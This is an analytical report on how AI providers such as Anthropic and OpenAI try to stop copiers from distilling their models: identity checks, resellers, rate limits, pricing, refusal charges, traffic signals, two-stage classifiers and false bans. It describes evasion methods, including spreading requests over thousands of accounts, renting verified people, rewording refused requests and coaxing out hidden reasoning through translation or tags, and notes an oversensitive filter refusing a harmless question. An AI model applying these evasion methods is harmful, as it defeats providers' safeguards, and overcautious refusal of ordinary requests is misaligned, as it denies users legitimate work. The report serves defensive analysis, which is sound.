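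This is probably the most revenue that perfect enforcement would have cost Anthropic over those months. Some resellers' customers live in countries where they could buy from Anthropic directly, and they would presumably do so if the reseller disappeared. The lost profit would be smaller still, because Anthropic pays for the computing needed to answer these requests. The figure also doesn't measure copying, because it includes resellers' ordinary customers.

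Anthropic explains that violators keep paying until it finds and blocks them, which takes time. That is surely true, but it also means that Anthropic earns more if it bans them slowly. It doesn't seem to have given in to this incentive entirely. It tightened its checks in August and September, and Russian account holders reported mass bans in October, the month it filed for the listing.

### When another company makes the sale

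Customers can also buy the same models from companies other than the developer. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), OpenAI's flagship has been on sale through Amazon's cloud platform since 8 September. Customers there deal with Amazon, so Amazon holds most of whatever evidence of their identity exists. OpenAI warns customers that approval on one access path doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

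When a customer buys access through a cloud company such as Amazon, the developer can't easily see the customer's name, card or network address, or tell whether it has already banned the same person from its own API. Anthropic says it gives cloud companies technical indicators of copying. These help Amazon recognise an operator Anthropic has already identified, but not a new one.

In some respects, a cloud company knows its customers better than an AI developer does. If a manufacturer has rented servers from Amazon for ten years, Amazon has its payment history and a sales representative who visits it. Cloud companies are more easily deceived by new customers with respectable paperwork, such as the reported shell companies.

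Smaller intermediaries let customers avoid the developer's check without any deception. Make, whose software automates office tasks, told customers who had connected their own OpenAI accounts that after a certain date they would have to verify to keep using reasoning models, or switch to an OpenAI model without reasoning. Customers who bought their AI through Make could switch to GPT-5 using Make's own access. Apiframe, which sells many companies' image models through a single API, offers OpenAI's GPT Image 2 with "No OpenAI account required" and promises that new customers can generate images within minutes.

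Both intermediaries sell openly, unlike the transfer stations. OpenAI can require documents from such an intermediary and cut it off if someone uses it to copy a model. But OpenAI knows no more about the intermediary's users than the intermediary has found out. It could require intermediaries to check their customers before reselling access, though it might lose those that compete on convenience.

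### What the checks cost

For each applicant, a provider pays a fee to the verification company and some of its own staff's time. It also loses the honest customers who give up or fail. The expected cost per applicant is roughly

f + r + d × v

where f is the fee, r the average cost of staff review, d the share of applicants who are honest but drop out or fail, and v the profit the provider would have made from each of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fee is $2, review costs $1, 5% of applicants are lost and each would have brought in $500. The checking costs $3 per applicant and the lost custom $25. With numbers anything like these, a provider should worry less about the verification company's prices than about blurry photographs and people who refuse to show their faces.

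Some customers refuse the check. One, in the thread about GPT-5 streaming, had bought $50 of credit before finding out about it. He argued that OpenAI knew his name and card number, that his bank had verified him, and that there was no need for biometric data. Another promised to abandon the API for good if Google's next model proved much better. The argument about the card is weakened by the many copiers who have paid with virtual cards or used other people's accounts, but a customer with a real card has some reason to resent the check.

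OpenAI's identity checks can block even customers in its top usage tier. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, one such customer reports that Persona, the identity-checking service, rejected his valid document. He blamed this on having aged in the 12 years since the photograph was taken. He had been sharing his company's data with OpenAI for months in return for free use of models that he then couldn't access. Support staff sent him standard articles or didn't reply.

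Forum complaints can't show how often these problems happen, because people rarely post about a check that worked. One user who did, in *New GPT Image Model in the API*, finished in under a minute and found the check barely more intrusive than showing ID in a shop. Anthropic says its own check usually takes under five minutes.

### Faces, refusals and appeals

Many developers object mainly to a third party holding their biometric data. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* predicted that the data would end up with hackers, or at auction when the verification company went bankrupt. When Anthropic began its own checks, TechRadar reported similar worries among Claude users about what would happen to their data.

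Anthropic says it leaves the images from its identity checks with Persona and looks at them there when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. It also says that it doesn't train models on them, and that its contracts allow its partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. It will still hand over data in response to a valid legal demand.

These promises limit what the companies will do deliberately. They offer less protection against a break-in, and two of the largest AI providers use the same verification company, which makes it a more attractive target. The harm would also last longer than in most thefts of account data, because a developer can replace a stolen API key but can't change their face.

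OpenAI's answer to complaints about refusals is much less satisfactory. It won't manually override a result or give further details of a decision. It offers a retry or an appeal in some cases, and lets people who fail keep the access they already have. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also rules out exceptions for users asked for documents. Anthropic at least lets people try several times, contact staff through a form and appeal against bans.

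Companies have a decent reason to say little about each refusal, since a detailed explanation would teach resellers how to pass the checks. That doesn't justify denying customers a human review, because mistakes happen. OpenAI, for example, apologised for its own error that disrupted access in its Daybreak programme, which gives approved users access to cybersecurity features. It told some of those affected to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

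*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raises a more general objection. It opposes broad legal requirements for AI companies to know their customers, though it accepts them in limited cases such as early access to the most advanced systems. It argues in part that such rules only make sense if a company can tell precisely when a customer is doing the risky thing. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which they can identify by counting the cash, but AI providers have no such threshold for the copying of models. The objection is weaker against a check that a provider adopts voluntarily, as long as customers can use another provider.

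### Renting a verified person

Identity verification can establish that a real person with a real passport opened an account, but not who sends the prompts afterwards. The person who passed the check can give the API key to a reseller and never use the account again, without having told the provider anything false about their identity. Requiring a new selfie every month might not reveal the handover, because the same person could keep taking them.

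Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu used 273 accounts to extract and clean up reasoning traces, with 770,609 exchanges in ten days, or about 2,800 per account. Under a strict rule of one person per account, Zhipu would have needed 273 people willing to spend a few minutes on an identity check on camera, which doesn't seem hard for a company or a well-organised reseller to arrange. Alibaba would have needed over 3,500 people at the peak of its campaign. That would have been more trouble, but it could probably have recruited them by offering a modest payment.

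Copiers who use stolen keys, shared subscriptions or bought transcripts would need few recruits or none.

Verification should still make bans work better. A reseller who loses a verified account needs another person to verify a new one, and the provider can permanently refuse the first person if it recognises them. The records can also help the provider connect accounts. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* argues that a reviewer who looks at accounts one at a time will miss a coordinated campaign, and that the provider has to work out who is behind the accounts. Didit sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Anthropic and OpenAI do describe finding coordinated groups.

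Verification alone has not had encouraging results so far. OpenAI's check had existed for more than a year when thousands of users tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July 2026. The people responsible must either have got through the check or not have had to take it.

Anthropic has had more success lately, apparently for other reasons. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic credits safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning and make proxy networks harder to use. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The stricter user checks of August and September may have contributed, but the reported fall is in reasoning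 tokens extracted and doesn't separate the effect of those checks from that of the other measures.

Verification would probably work best against networks that send only a few requests through each account. The 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay carried only about 56 requests each in ten days. If every account needed its own person, Moonshot would have to recruit 5,380 people to send very few requests each. Its obvious response would be to recruit a few hundred and send far more through each, as Zhipu did, provided the accounts' usage limits allowed it.

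## Usage limits and prices as a barrier

Even after a copier has opened an account, the provider can limit how much text the copier gets through it. Providers cap each account's requests per minute and spending per month, and they charge for every token. A copier would soon reach these caps with one account but may never reach them if it spreads its requests across thousands.

### How a rate limit works

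The Claude API enforces its limits with a common method called the token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Confusingly, the tokens in the name are permits, not pieces of text. The rule is simple:

1. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to C permits.
2. The system adds r permits per second until the bucket is full.
3. Each request uses up one permit. If the bucket is empty, the system refuses the request.

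Suppose a limit allows a burst of C = 10 requests and restores r = 1 request per second. A customer who has been idle can send ten requests at once, but an immediate eleventh gets an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. Over T seconds the customer can send at most C + rT requests, or 70 in the first minute and 60 in each minute after that if they keep sending at the limit.

A provider can limit text as well as requests by deducting one permit for every token of text. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately for each model, and a customer who reaches the limit on any of them has to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes similar counts per minute and per day. OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow, and advises customers above a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

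Both companies apply these limits to whole organisations. Someone copying a model can't get round them by creating more API keys under the same organisation, so they need more organisations. OpenAI leaves customers to limit their own users, and suggests a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who uses too much.

### How an account earns higher limits

Both companies sort customers into tiers. The table shows the standard limits in November 2026, with the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

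| Tier | How an organisation gets there | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Evaluation | New, or with little usage history | Not published | Below the Start limits |
| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and good standing | $500 | 400,000 output |
| Anthropic, Build | The same | $1,000 | 1 million output |
| Anthropic, Scale | The same | $200,000 | 2 million output |
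| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI, Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 40 million |

The monthly spending cap restricts a copier with a fairly new account more than the rate limit does. An account in Anthropic's Start tier that generated Opus 5.5 output at its rate limit would spend $8 a minute and reach its $500 monthly cap in about an hour.

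Anthropic describes the low starting limits of its Evaluation tier as a measure against fraud and abuse, and raises them automatically as the customer builds a history. OpenAI's tiers now depend only on payment. The $500 required for the highest tier is credit, not a fee, and someone copying a model would want to spend it on tokens anyway.

According to the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, OpenAI also once required customers to pay a total of $1,000 and wait at least 30 days after their first payment to reach the top tier. By September 2026 OpenAI had dropped the waiting period, and by November it had halved the amount. Anthropic once had mandatory waiting periods as well, with longer ones for higher tiers. Waiting periods hinder a copier more than an honest customer because a copier has to start again after every ban, although it can prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones.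 But a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular can't wait 30 days, and the companies presumably want its business.

Buying through a cloud company can add a human check. Customers who get Anthropic's own platform through Amazon Web Services (AWS) don't get higher limits automatically. AWS tells them to ask their Anthropic account representative, who can then ask what the extra capacity is for.

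### Limits also ration computing

Providers have a finite number of chips, and one customer's heavy use can slow the service for everybody else. Both companies give this as a reason for their limits, so it would be wrong to treat every limit as a defence against copying.

Some details of Anthropic's rules only make sense as a way to ration computing. When a customer resends text that Anthropic has recently processed and stored, the repeated part doesn't count towards the input limit on current models. Anthropic gives the example of a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute who can in practice send 10 million, because 80% of the text is repeated. This makes sense if the aim is to save computing, since reusing stored text takes less work. It would be an odd defence against copying, because a copier may well put the same long instructions in front of thousands of different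 questions.

Anthropic allows customers in the Start tier a quarter as much output per minute from its Fable models as from Opus 5.5. The Fable models may simply take more computing to run, so the lower limit isn't necessarily extra protection for the company's most capable models. OpenAI gives Astra, its flagship, the same standard limits as two of its other models.

### Why limits per account miss most of the copying

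Anthropic's February disclosure described 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports the same totals. Moonshot's ten-day relay of its own customers' questions averaged about 56 exchanges per account, and the July attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning averaged about four per user.

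These numbers are very small for an API customer. Assuming 5,000 output tokens per exchange, a Start-tier account could generate all 667 exchanges in just over eight minutes. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a human user sends at most a few hundred prompts a day, while a coding agent working on its own can make thousands. The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six exchanges a day.

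A lower limit would force copiers to use more accounts. To collect X exchanges in D days under a limit of L exchanges per account per day, a copier needs at least

X ÷ (L × D)

accounts. Suppose the 16 million exchanges took 60 days. Under a limit of 100 a day, the copiers would have needed about 2,700 accounts, a fraction of what they had. Under a limit of ten a day they would have needed about 27,000, only slightly more than Anthropic found. A limit of ten a day would make the API useless to nearly every developer. The chat assistant on a small shop's website could use it up in a quarter of an hour.

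Some of the 24,000 accounts probably carried far more than the average of 667 exchanges, and lower limits would have affected those accounts. Even at the peak of its campaign, Alibaba's accounts averaged around 850 exchanges a day, which is within the range of an ordinary coding agent.

Limits are more useful when combined with fast bans. If a provider closes an account after time T, the account can have sent at most C + rT requests, so a low rate makes a quick ban much more effective. Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. In two hours, a Start-tier account could reach its $500 monthly cap, with more than 4,000 exchanges at the token counts assumed below. An account limited to five exchanges a minute would have sent about 600. This is a good reason to keep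 new accounts on low limits, even though it inconveniences new developers with urgent projects.

### What an exchange costs a copier

A copier pays for tokens and for accounts. Its cost per exchange is

p + a/q

where p is the price of the tokens in one exchange, a is the price of an account, and q is the number of exchanges the account yields before the provider bans it. The price of an account includes whatever the copier pays for a phone number, a virtual card, a person willing to pass an identity check, and any credit it loses in the ban.

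The providers haven't said how long the copied exchanges were, so these figures are based on an assumed 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens each. At Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens, the input costs 0.8 cents and the output 10 cents, so p is $0.108. Sixteen million exchanges would then cost about $1.7 million, which wouldn't deter a company serious about training a competitive model.

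The account price adds little when each account lasts for hundreds of exchanges, but a lot when it lasts for only a few. The table uses the same p throughout.

| Case | Exchanges per account (q) | Account price that doubles the cost | Added per exchange by a $10 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February disclosure | 667 | $72 | 1.5 cents |
| Moonshot's ten-day relay | 56 | $6 | 18 cents |
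| OpenAI's July case | 4 | 43 cents | $2.50 |

The values of q are probably too low. Moonshot's accounts may have kept working after the ten days, and the operators in July may have deliberately sent only a few requests from each. If accounts became expensive, a copier would try to send more requests from each one, though this would make the accounts easier to find in the traffic. The $6 would therefore double the cost of the relay as Moonshot ran it, but after adapting, Moonshot would pay less than double.

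A provider could instead raise p by charging everyone more for tokens, but that would be a very expensive way to deter copiers. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue from customers who pay by use at about $3.8 billion. Doubling the price would have cost the February copiers about $1.7 million more, and honest customers billions more. A higher account price mostly spares heavy honest users, who need only one account for their many requests, but it's harder on a student who wants to try the API for an afternoon.

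Some copiers pay much less than list price. The batch discount halves p, and batch requests have separate limits, which allow up to 200,000 in the queue even in the Start tier. Someone using a stolen key pays nothing for tokens, so only a/q remains. Discussing the February disclosure, Interconnects noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether the copiers used the API, the chat app or its coding tool Claude Code. If they used subscriptions for the chat app or Claude Code, $1.7 million could be far too high.

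### Why bulk buyers like subscriptions

A flat monthly price works for a provider as long as most subscribers use much less than their allowance. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said one person on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of its models (Al-Sibai, *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits*).

Even $10,000 of usage would be fifty times the subscription's $200 price. At the assumed 10.8 cents per exchange, that is about 93,000 exchanges, for which the subscriber would pay about a fifth of a cent each. If a copier could get as much from every subscription, 16 million exchanges would take about 173 subscriptions and cost about $35,000. The subscriber's usage was extreme, and Anthropic responded with tighter limits, but the price gap explains why copiers were buying premium subscriptions in bulk, as the American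 security agencies found.

A weekly cap is meant to remove the advantage of using an account round the clock. Anthropic already had a limit that reset every five hours, and subscribers on its most expensive plan could send up to 900 messages in that time. Someone who works 40 hours a week, or eight of these periods, can send about 7,200 messages a week, while a team that shares the account round the clock, or a script that never stops, can send about 30,000.

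Anthropic's weekly caps on Claude use took effect on 28 August 2025. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* reported that the company wanted to discourage account sharing, resale and constant background use, and expected fewer than 5% of subscribers to notice. The $200 plan allowed 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-range model at the time, but only 24 to 40 hours with the stronger Opus 4. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans could pay API prices for use beyond their limits.

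A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance was still enough for more than one person to use the account continuously. The Opus allowance was much tighter, and a copier is more likely to want the strongest model. The 2025 caps also made cheap plans better value for Sonnet. The $20 plan came with 40 to 80 hours, so a subscriber who paid ten times as much got only about six times the usage. A bulk buyer who wanted only Sonnet would have done best with many $20 accounts, and spreading usage this way also draws the least attention to any one account.

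The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. A new subscriber usually takes time to find enough uses for the model to reach that limit, while someone copying the model can start with a million prompts ready to send.

### The difficulty of closing the gap

Automated software made the problem more expensive in 2026, even when users were honest. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes people running OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for autonomous agents, on Claude subscriptions, sometimes 24 hours a day. From 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting such outside tools use the subscription allowance, and users had to pay API rates for them. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic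 Shifts Claude AI to Pay-As-You-Go Pricing for Third-Party Tools*. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance.

Users could still connect OpenClaw through a Claude Code command that scripts can run. Anthropic planned to end this on 15 June. Subscribers would have received a separate monthly credit for automated use, from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, and paid API prices after using it up. The change would have removed most of the advantage of a subscription for anyone collecting training data with a script.

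Anthropic paused the plan just before it was due to start, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). Anthropic told The Decoder that it wanted the plan to fit how people used the product. The Decoder thought the likelier reasons were a possible price cut by OpenAI and Anthropic's coming stock-market listing, since a company about to list doesn't want to lose customers over a billing change. If that is right, competition for honest developers preserved low-priced access that people copying models could also use.

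### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic's newer models have classifiers, programs that check requests and can refuse them. In June 2026 Anthropic didn't charge for requests refused before the model had written anything. Someone trying to copy a model could therefore keep rewording a forbidden request, without paying for these refusals, until a version was accepted.

According to Clubic, Anthropic has charged for some of these refusals since 24 September. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three categories that are charged: requests that could enable biological harm, requests that could help develop a competing AI model, and attempts to make the model reproduce its hidden reasoning. Anthropic says it chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. Other refusals, including those for cybersecurity, remain free if they come before any output. All refused requests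 count towards the rate limit.

The charge is small, because a request refused at the start has no output to pay for. With the 2,000 input tokens assumed earlier, a refusal costs 0.8 cents. If the classifier refuses a share b of a copier's requests, each successful exchange costs

p + 0.8 cents × b ÷ (1 − b)

before the cost of accounts. At 90% refused, that is 18 cents instead of 10.8. At 99% it is 90 cents. The charge therefore does little unless the classifier already stops nearly everything, and in that case the copier's main problem is getting any usable answers.

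For honest customers, too, the cost is small. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* repeats Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% false positives for its classifier against reasoning extraction. A customer who sends a million requests of the same length each month might pay up to $8 a month for those wrongly refused.

But false positives are unlikely to be spread evenly. Anthropic warns that a standing instruction to fill in a reasoning field before answering can cause a refusal, and a developer might have written that instruction long ago for harmless reasons. That developer could have a large share of their requests refused and pay for each refusal, while most customers see none. Anthropic advises changing the prompt instead of retrying.

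### What limits have cost in customers

Anthropic's limits annoyed people well before copying became the main public reason for them. In July 2025, subscribers on the $200 plan were blocked after a few requests, with no announcement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code*. Their limits already varied with server load, so they couldn't easily tell what they had paid for. When the weekly caps followed, one user blamed the heaviest users for "ruining everything."

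Subscribers are suing Anthropic in California over the usage it advertised for its most expensive plans. In September 2026 the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. A vague allowance lets a provider tighten limits quickly when it finds a problem, but customers can then argue that they didn't get what they bought.

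By May 2026 OpenAI was courting customers unhappy with Claude's limits, Axios reported. Business customers complain instead about paying by use, which removes the cap on their bills. Axios reported that ServiceNow, Uber and other companies had already used up their AI token budgets for the year. The Decoder reported that a growing number of companies were cutting their spending after bills rose from $200 flat rates to several thousand dollars a month.

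It's hard to say how many customers left. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, the year it introduced the weekly caps, so the departures can't have hurt it much. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, which may have made it easier to risk annoying subscribers than API customers.

Anthropic also seems to have given up only modest revenue by blocking copiers. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million to $20 million, depending on the mix of input and output, so the total was probably in the tens of millions of dollars. That is much less than the 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue that came from customers who broke its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company warned investors tighter restrictions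 on these customers could slow its growth.

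## Finding copiers in the traffic

A copier with thousands of accounts can keep each one well under its usage limits. But the same people run all the accounts for the same purpose, so the accounts tend to resemble each other. Providers look for these similarities in their records and also run programs that check each request as it comes in.

### What copying looks like

Anthropic's February disclosure includes an approximate version of a prompt that copiers sent repeatedly. It told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. A consultant might well write the same prompt, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of copying when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill that is valuable for training a model.

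The repetition comes from the way people build training sets. A student model needs many examples of each skill, and the easiest way to get them is to write one template and have software fill in the blanks. A shop's chat assistant also uses a template, but the shop's customers fill in the blanks, and they may ask about late parcels far more often than anything else. A copier's prompts are more likely to cover a subject evenly. This pattern doesn't help much in detecting Moonshot's relay of its own customers' questions.

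Payment and timing patterns across accounts can also point to copying. Anthropic interpreted the shared payment methods and coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts as signs of load balancing, in which software divides work among accounts to finish faster and attract less attention. Unrelated customers have little reason to speed up and pause at the same time.

The American security agencies published their own list of warning signs in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the list includes new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, use around the clock with no idle periods, and sudden changes in identifying metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, such as the network address. If an account moves overnight from a laptop in Ohio to a server in Singapore, someone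 else may have taken it over.

Nearly all of these signals can also have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Why a copier's traffic has it | Honest customers who may also have it |
|---|---|---|
| One template, many variations | Software generates the prompts | Researchers running a benchmark |
| A narrow subject at high volume | The student needs many examples of one skill | A company whose product does one thing |
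| Use at all hours | A script never stops | People running autonomous agents |
| Full use from the first day | The prompts are ready in advance | A business moving its product from another provider |
| Shared payment card | One operator pays for many accounts | An agency that manages its clients' accounts |
| Synchronised timing | One program distributes the requests | Businesses that schedule jobs on the hour |
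| Sudden change in metadata | Someone has sold or stolen the account | A company moving to new servers |

Companies that make synthetic data are especially hard to tell apart from copiers, because they also generate large numbers of similar examples for training models. The only difference may be that they have the provider's permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that it wants to raise awareness of adversarial distillation without discouraging authorised distillation or other legitimate uses. Traffic alone doesn't show who has permission, so the provider also has to check the customer's contract.

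### Linking the accounts

A provider can look for copiers by judging whether the text of a single request is suspicious, or by linking accounts to determine whether apparently separate customers are really one operator. Linking matters more against ordinary copying, because a request for a worked solution to a programming problem contains nothing suspicious.

In OpenAI's July case, the company noticed a two-day spike in requests with a particular extraction pattern, then searched for related prompt patterns and found a much larger cluster of users, The Tribune reported. If OpenAI had acted only on the users in the spike, it would presumably have missed more than 10,000 others. Each user sent so few requests that there was little to find by studying users individually.

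Payment details and timing can connect accounts even when their prompts have nothing in common. In describing Anthropic's defences, KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists repetition, similar wording, payment methods and the rhythm of requests as signs that together point to a campaign. A copier can rewrite its prompts fairly easily with a language model, but finding a separate card, network connection and working schedule for every account is harder.

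A provider can link only the accounts it sees. The NSA, CISA and FBI say copiers spread their traffic across providers and platforms partly to avoid detection at any single point. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI worked with outside providers in the July case to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through those providers' services. Sharing indicators with other companies also helps, but some parts of a copier's operation may still go unconnected to the rest.

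### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The purpose of some requests is clear from their wording. A user who asks Claude to write out its hidden reasoning from an earlier answer is seeking something Anthropic has decided not to sell. In October 2026 Anthropic described a two-stage classifier that blocks such attempts, including indirect ones. KultureGeek mentions requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to reproduce it between tags.

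The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Anthropic plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract copiers. Older and weaker models may not have it.

Anthropic had already used two stages in its filters against dangerous requests. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why. The researchers built a classifier that looked at both the user's request and the model's answer. It cut human testers' successful attempts to get past the filters by more than half, but increased computing by 50%. To save money, the researchers added a small, cheap classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate and more expensive classifier, which makes the decision.

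The cheap classifier can therefore make many mistakes without annoying anyone, because its flags lead to another check instead of a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that it flags 95% of extraction attempts and 5% of honest requests. The expensive classifier then confirms 95% of the attempts that reach it, and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest requests. Together they catch

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

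of the attempts and wrongly refuse

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

of honest requests. If the expensive classifier costs 20 times as much to run as the cheap one, checking every request with it would cost 20 units. With both stages the cost is about 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, since nearly all requests are honest and only 5% of those go further.

Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its distillation classifier and calls it "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against bioweapons, according to The Straits Times. It tested the classifier the right way, by having internal and external teams attack it and then fixing the weaknesses they found. But Anthropic concedes that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all its new protections, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

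The false positive rate also applies to a fairly easy version of the problem, because few honest customers need a model's hidden reasoning. A great many need ordinary answers such as working code, so a classifier that tried to detect people collecting those would probably make far more mistakes.

OpenAI takes a broadly similar approach. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes classifiers, API protections and investigations into coordinated distillation attempts. OpenAI says its updated safeguards are closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

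### How many flags are right

A false positive rate below 0.1% sounds very good, but it doesn't mean that 99.9% of flagged requests are copying. That depends on how common copying is. If d is the share of copying requests that the classifier catches, f its false positive rate and s the share of all requests that are copying, then the share of flags that are right is

d × s ÷ (d × s + f × (1 − s))

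The table uses Anthropic's upper limit of 0.1% for f and an assumed 90% for d. The counts are per million requests.

| Share of requests that are copying | Copying requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row. When copying is rare, even a tiny error rate on the many legitimate requests produces more false alarms than there are copying requests.

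Both ends of this range are plausible for a large provider. The nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign would be 0.5% of traffic at a provider handling 600 million requests a day, but 0.01% at one handling 30 billion. The share is also presumably higher among week-old accounts with virtual cards than among established manufacturers, so a new account that is flagged deserves more suspicion.

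Flags become less reliable as the provider's other defences improve. If identity checks and bans cut copiers' share from 0.5% to 0.01%, the same classifier's flags would go from mostly right to mostly wrong. A provider that had set up automatic bans before the drop would then be banning mainly honest people, unless it noticed and changed the rule.

Linking accounts helps because it adds a different kind of evidence. In the 0.01% case, the odds that a flagged request is copying are about 1 to 11. Suppose the account also shares a payment card with a banned account, and that this is 50 times as common among copiers as among honest customers. The odds rise to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so one moderately good link raises them as much as a fiftyfold increase in copying would. The factor of 50 is invented, and the multiplication works only if the two signals are independent, meaning that honest customers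 who trigger the classifier aren't also unusually likely to share cards with banned accounts.

### Refusals, reviews and bans

The 8% figure matters less for automatic refusals than for bans. On average, an honest customer has at most about one request in a thousand refused, and can usually rephrase it, while a ban can take a working product offline.

A rule that banned an account at its first flag would be absurd. With a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each request, an honest customer who sends n requests gets at least one with probability

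1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% after 1,000 requests and practically certain after 10,000. People who run autonomous agents can send thousands of requests a day, so they would be among the first to go.

The proportion of an account's requests that the classifier flags would be a better measure. An honest account with 10,000 requests should have about ten flags, while an account used only for extraction should have thousands. But this assumes that false flags are spread evenly across accounts. A developer whose standing instruction keeps triggering the classifier would look just like a copier. A person who read a few of the requests could probably tell the difference.

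People can't read all the flagged requests, though. If a provider handled a billion requests a day, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about a million false flags a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing groups of linked accounts is much more manageable, because a few samples may show what thousands of accounts are doing.

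According to Radar Digital, Anthropic puts stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract a model's reasoning, and may then ban them. A ban within two hours keeps the copier from collecting much, but it leaves little time for a careful review, so the company has to correct mistakes on appeal.

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKDiario, so even a small error rate matters. If it acted against 10,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about 1% of them, it would wrongly ban or restrict 100 honest customers. Some of the actions may be less severe than a ban, since OpenAI said it had "banned or restricted" accounts in the July case.

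Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe what a ban can be like. Yobelock, who wrote *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, had been building software that rewrites marketing copy. They blamed the ban on their more than 100 automated test cases and their use of Evals, OpenAI's own tool for testing prompts. More than two weeks later they had no useful answer. Support staff either ignored the tickets or said Yobelock's email address didn't exist, although OpenAI had sent the ban notice to that address.

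The other customer, in *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, ran a tool that produced reports from a database and another that analysed marketing images. After OpenAI banned the company's account, they appealed, heard nothing and opened a second account, which OpenAI banned for "Recidivism". A week before the first ban, the customer had replaced their API key because of $100 of unexpected charges. They wondered whether this had caused the flag.

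If a thief was using the key for distillation, OpenAI may have correctly identified the traffic as copying but blamed the wrong person. The second ban also shows how linking accounts can make an error worse, because a provider that has wrongly labelled someone a copier can then find and close their other accounts.

Both stories are unverified, and a real copier would also claim to be innocent, so they can't show how often OpenAI bans customers by mistake. But a customer whose business application stops working needs an answer within days, whichever side is right, and a provider that bans automatically should at least have someone to read appeals.

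Researchers who test models face a related problem. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on prompts about developing advanced language models, critics worried that the restrictions would hinder academic benchmarking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The model's safety filters were also oversensitive at first. The journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and was moved to a less capable model, although the question later worked normally. That mistake was unrelated to distillation, but it shows that an average error rate can hide errors on very ordinary questions.

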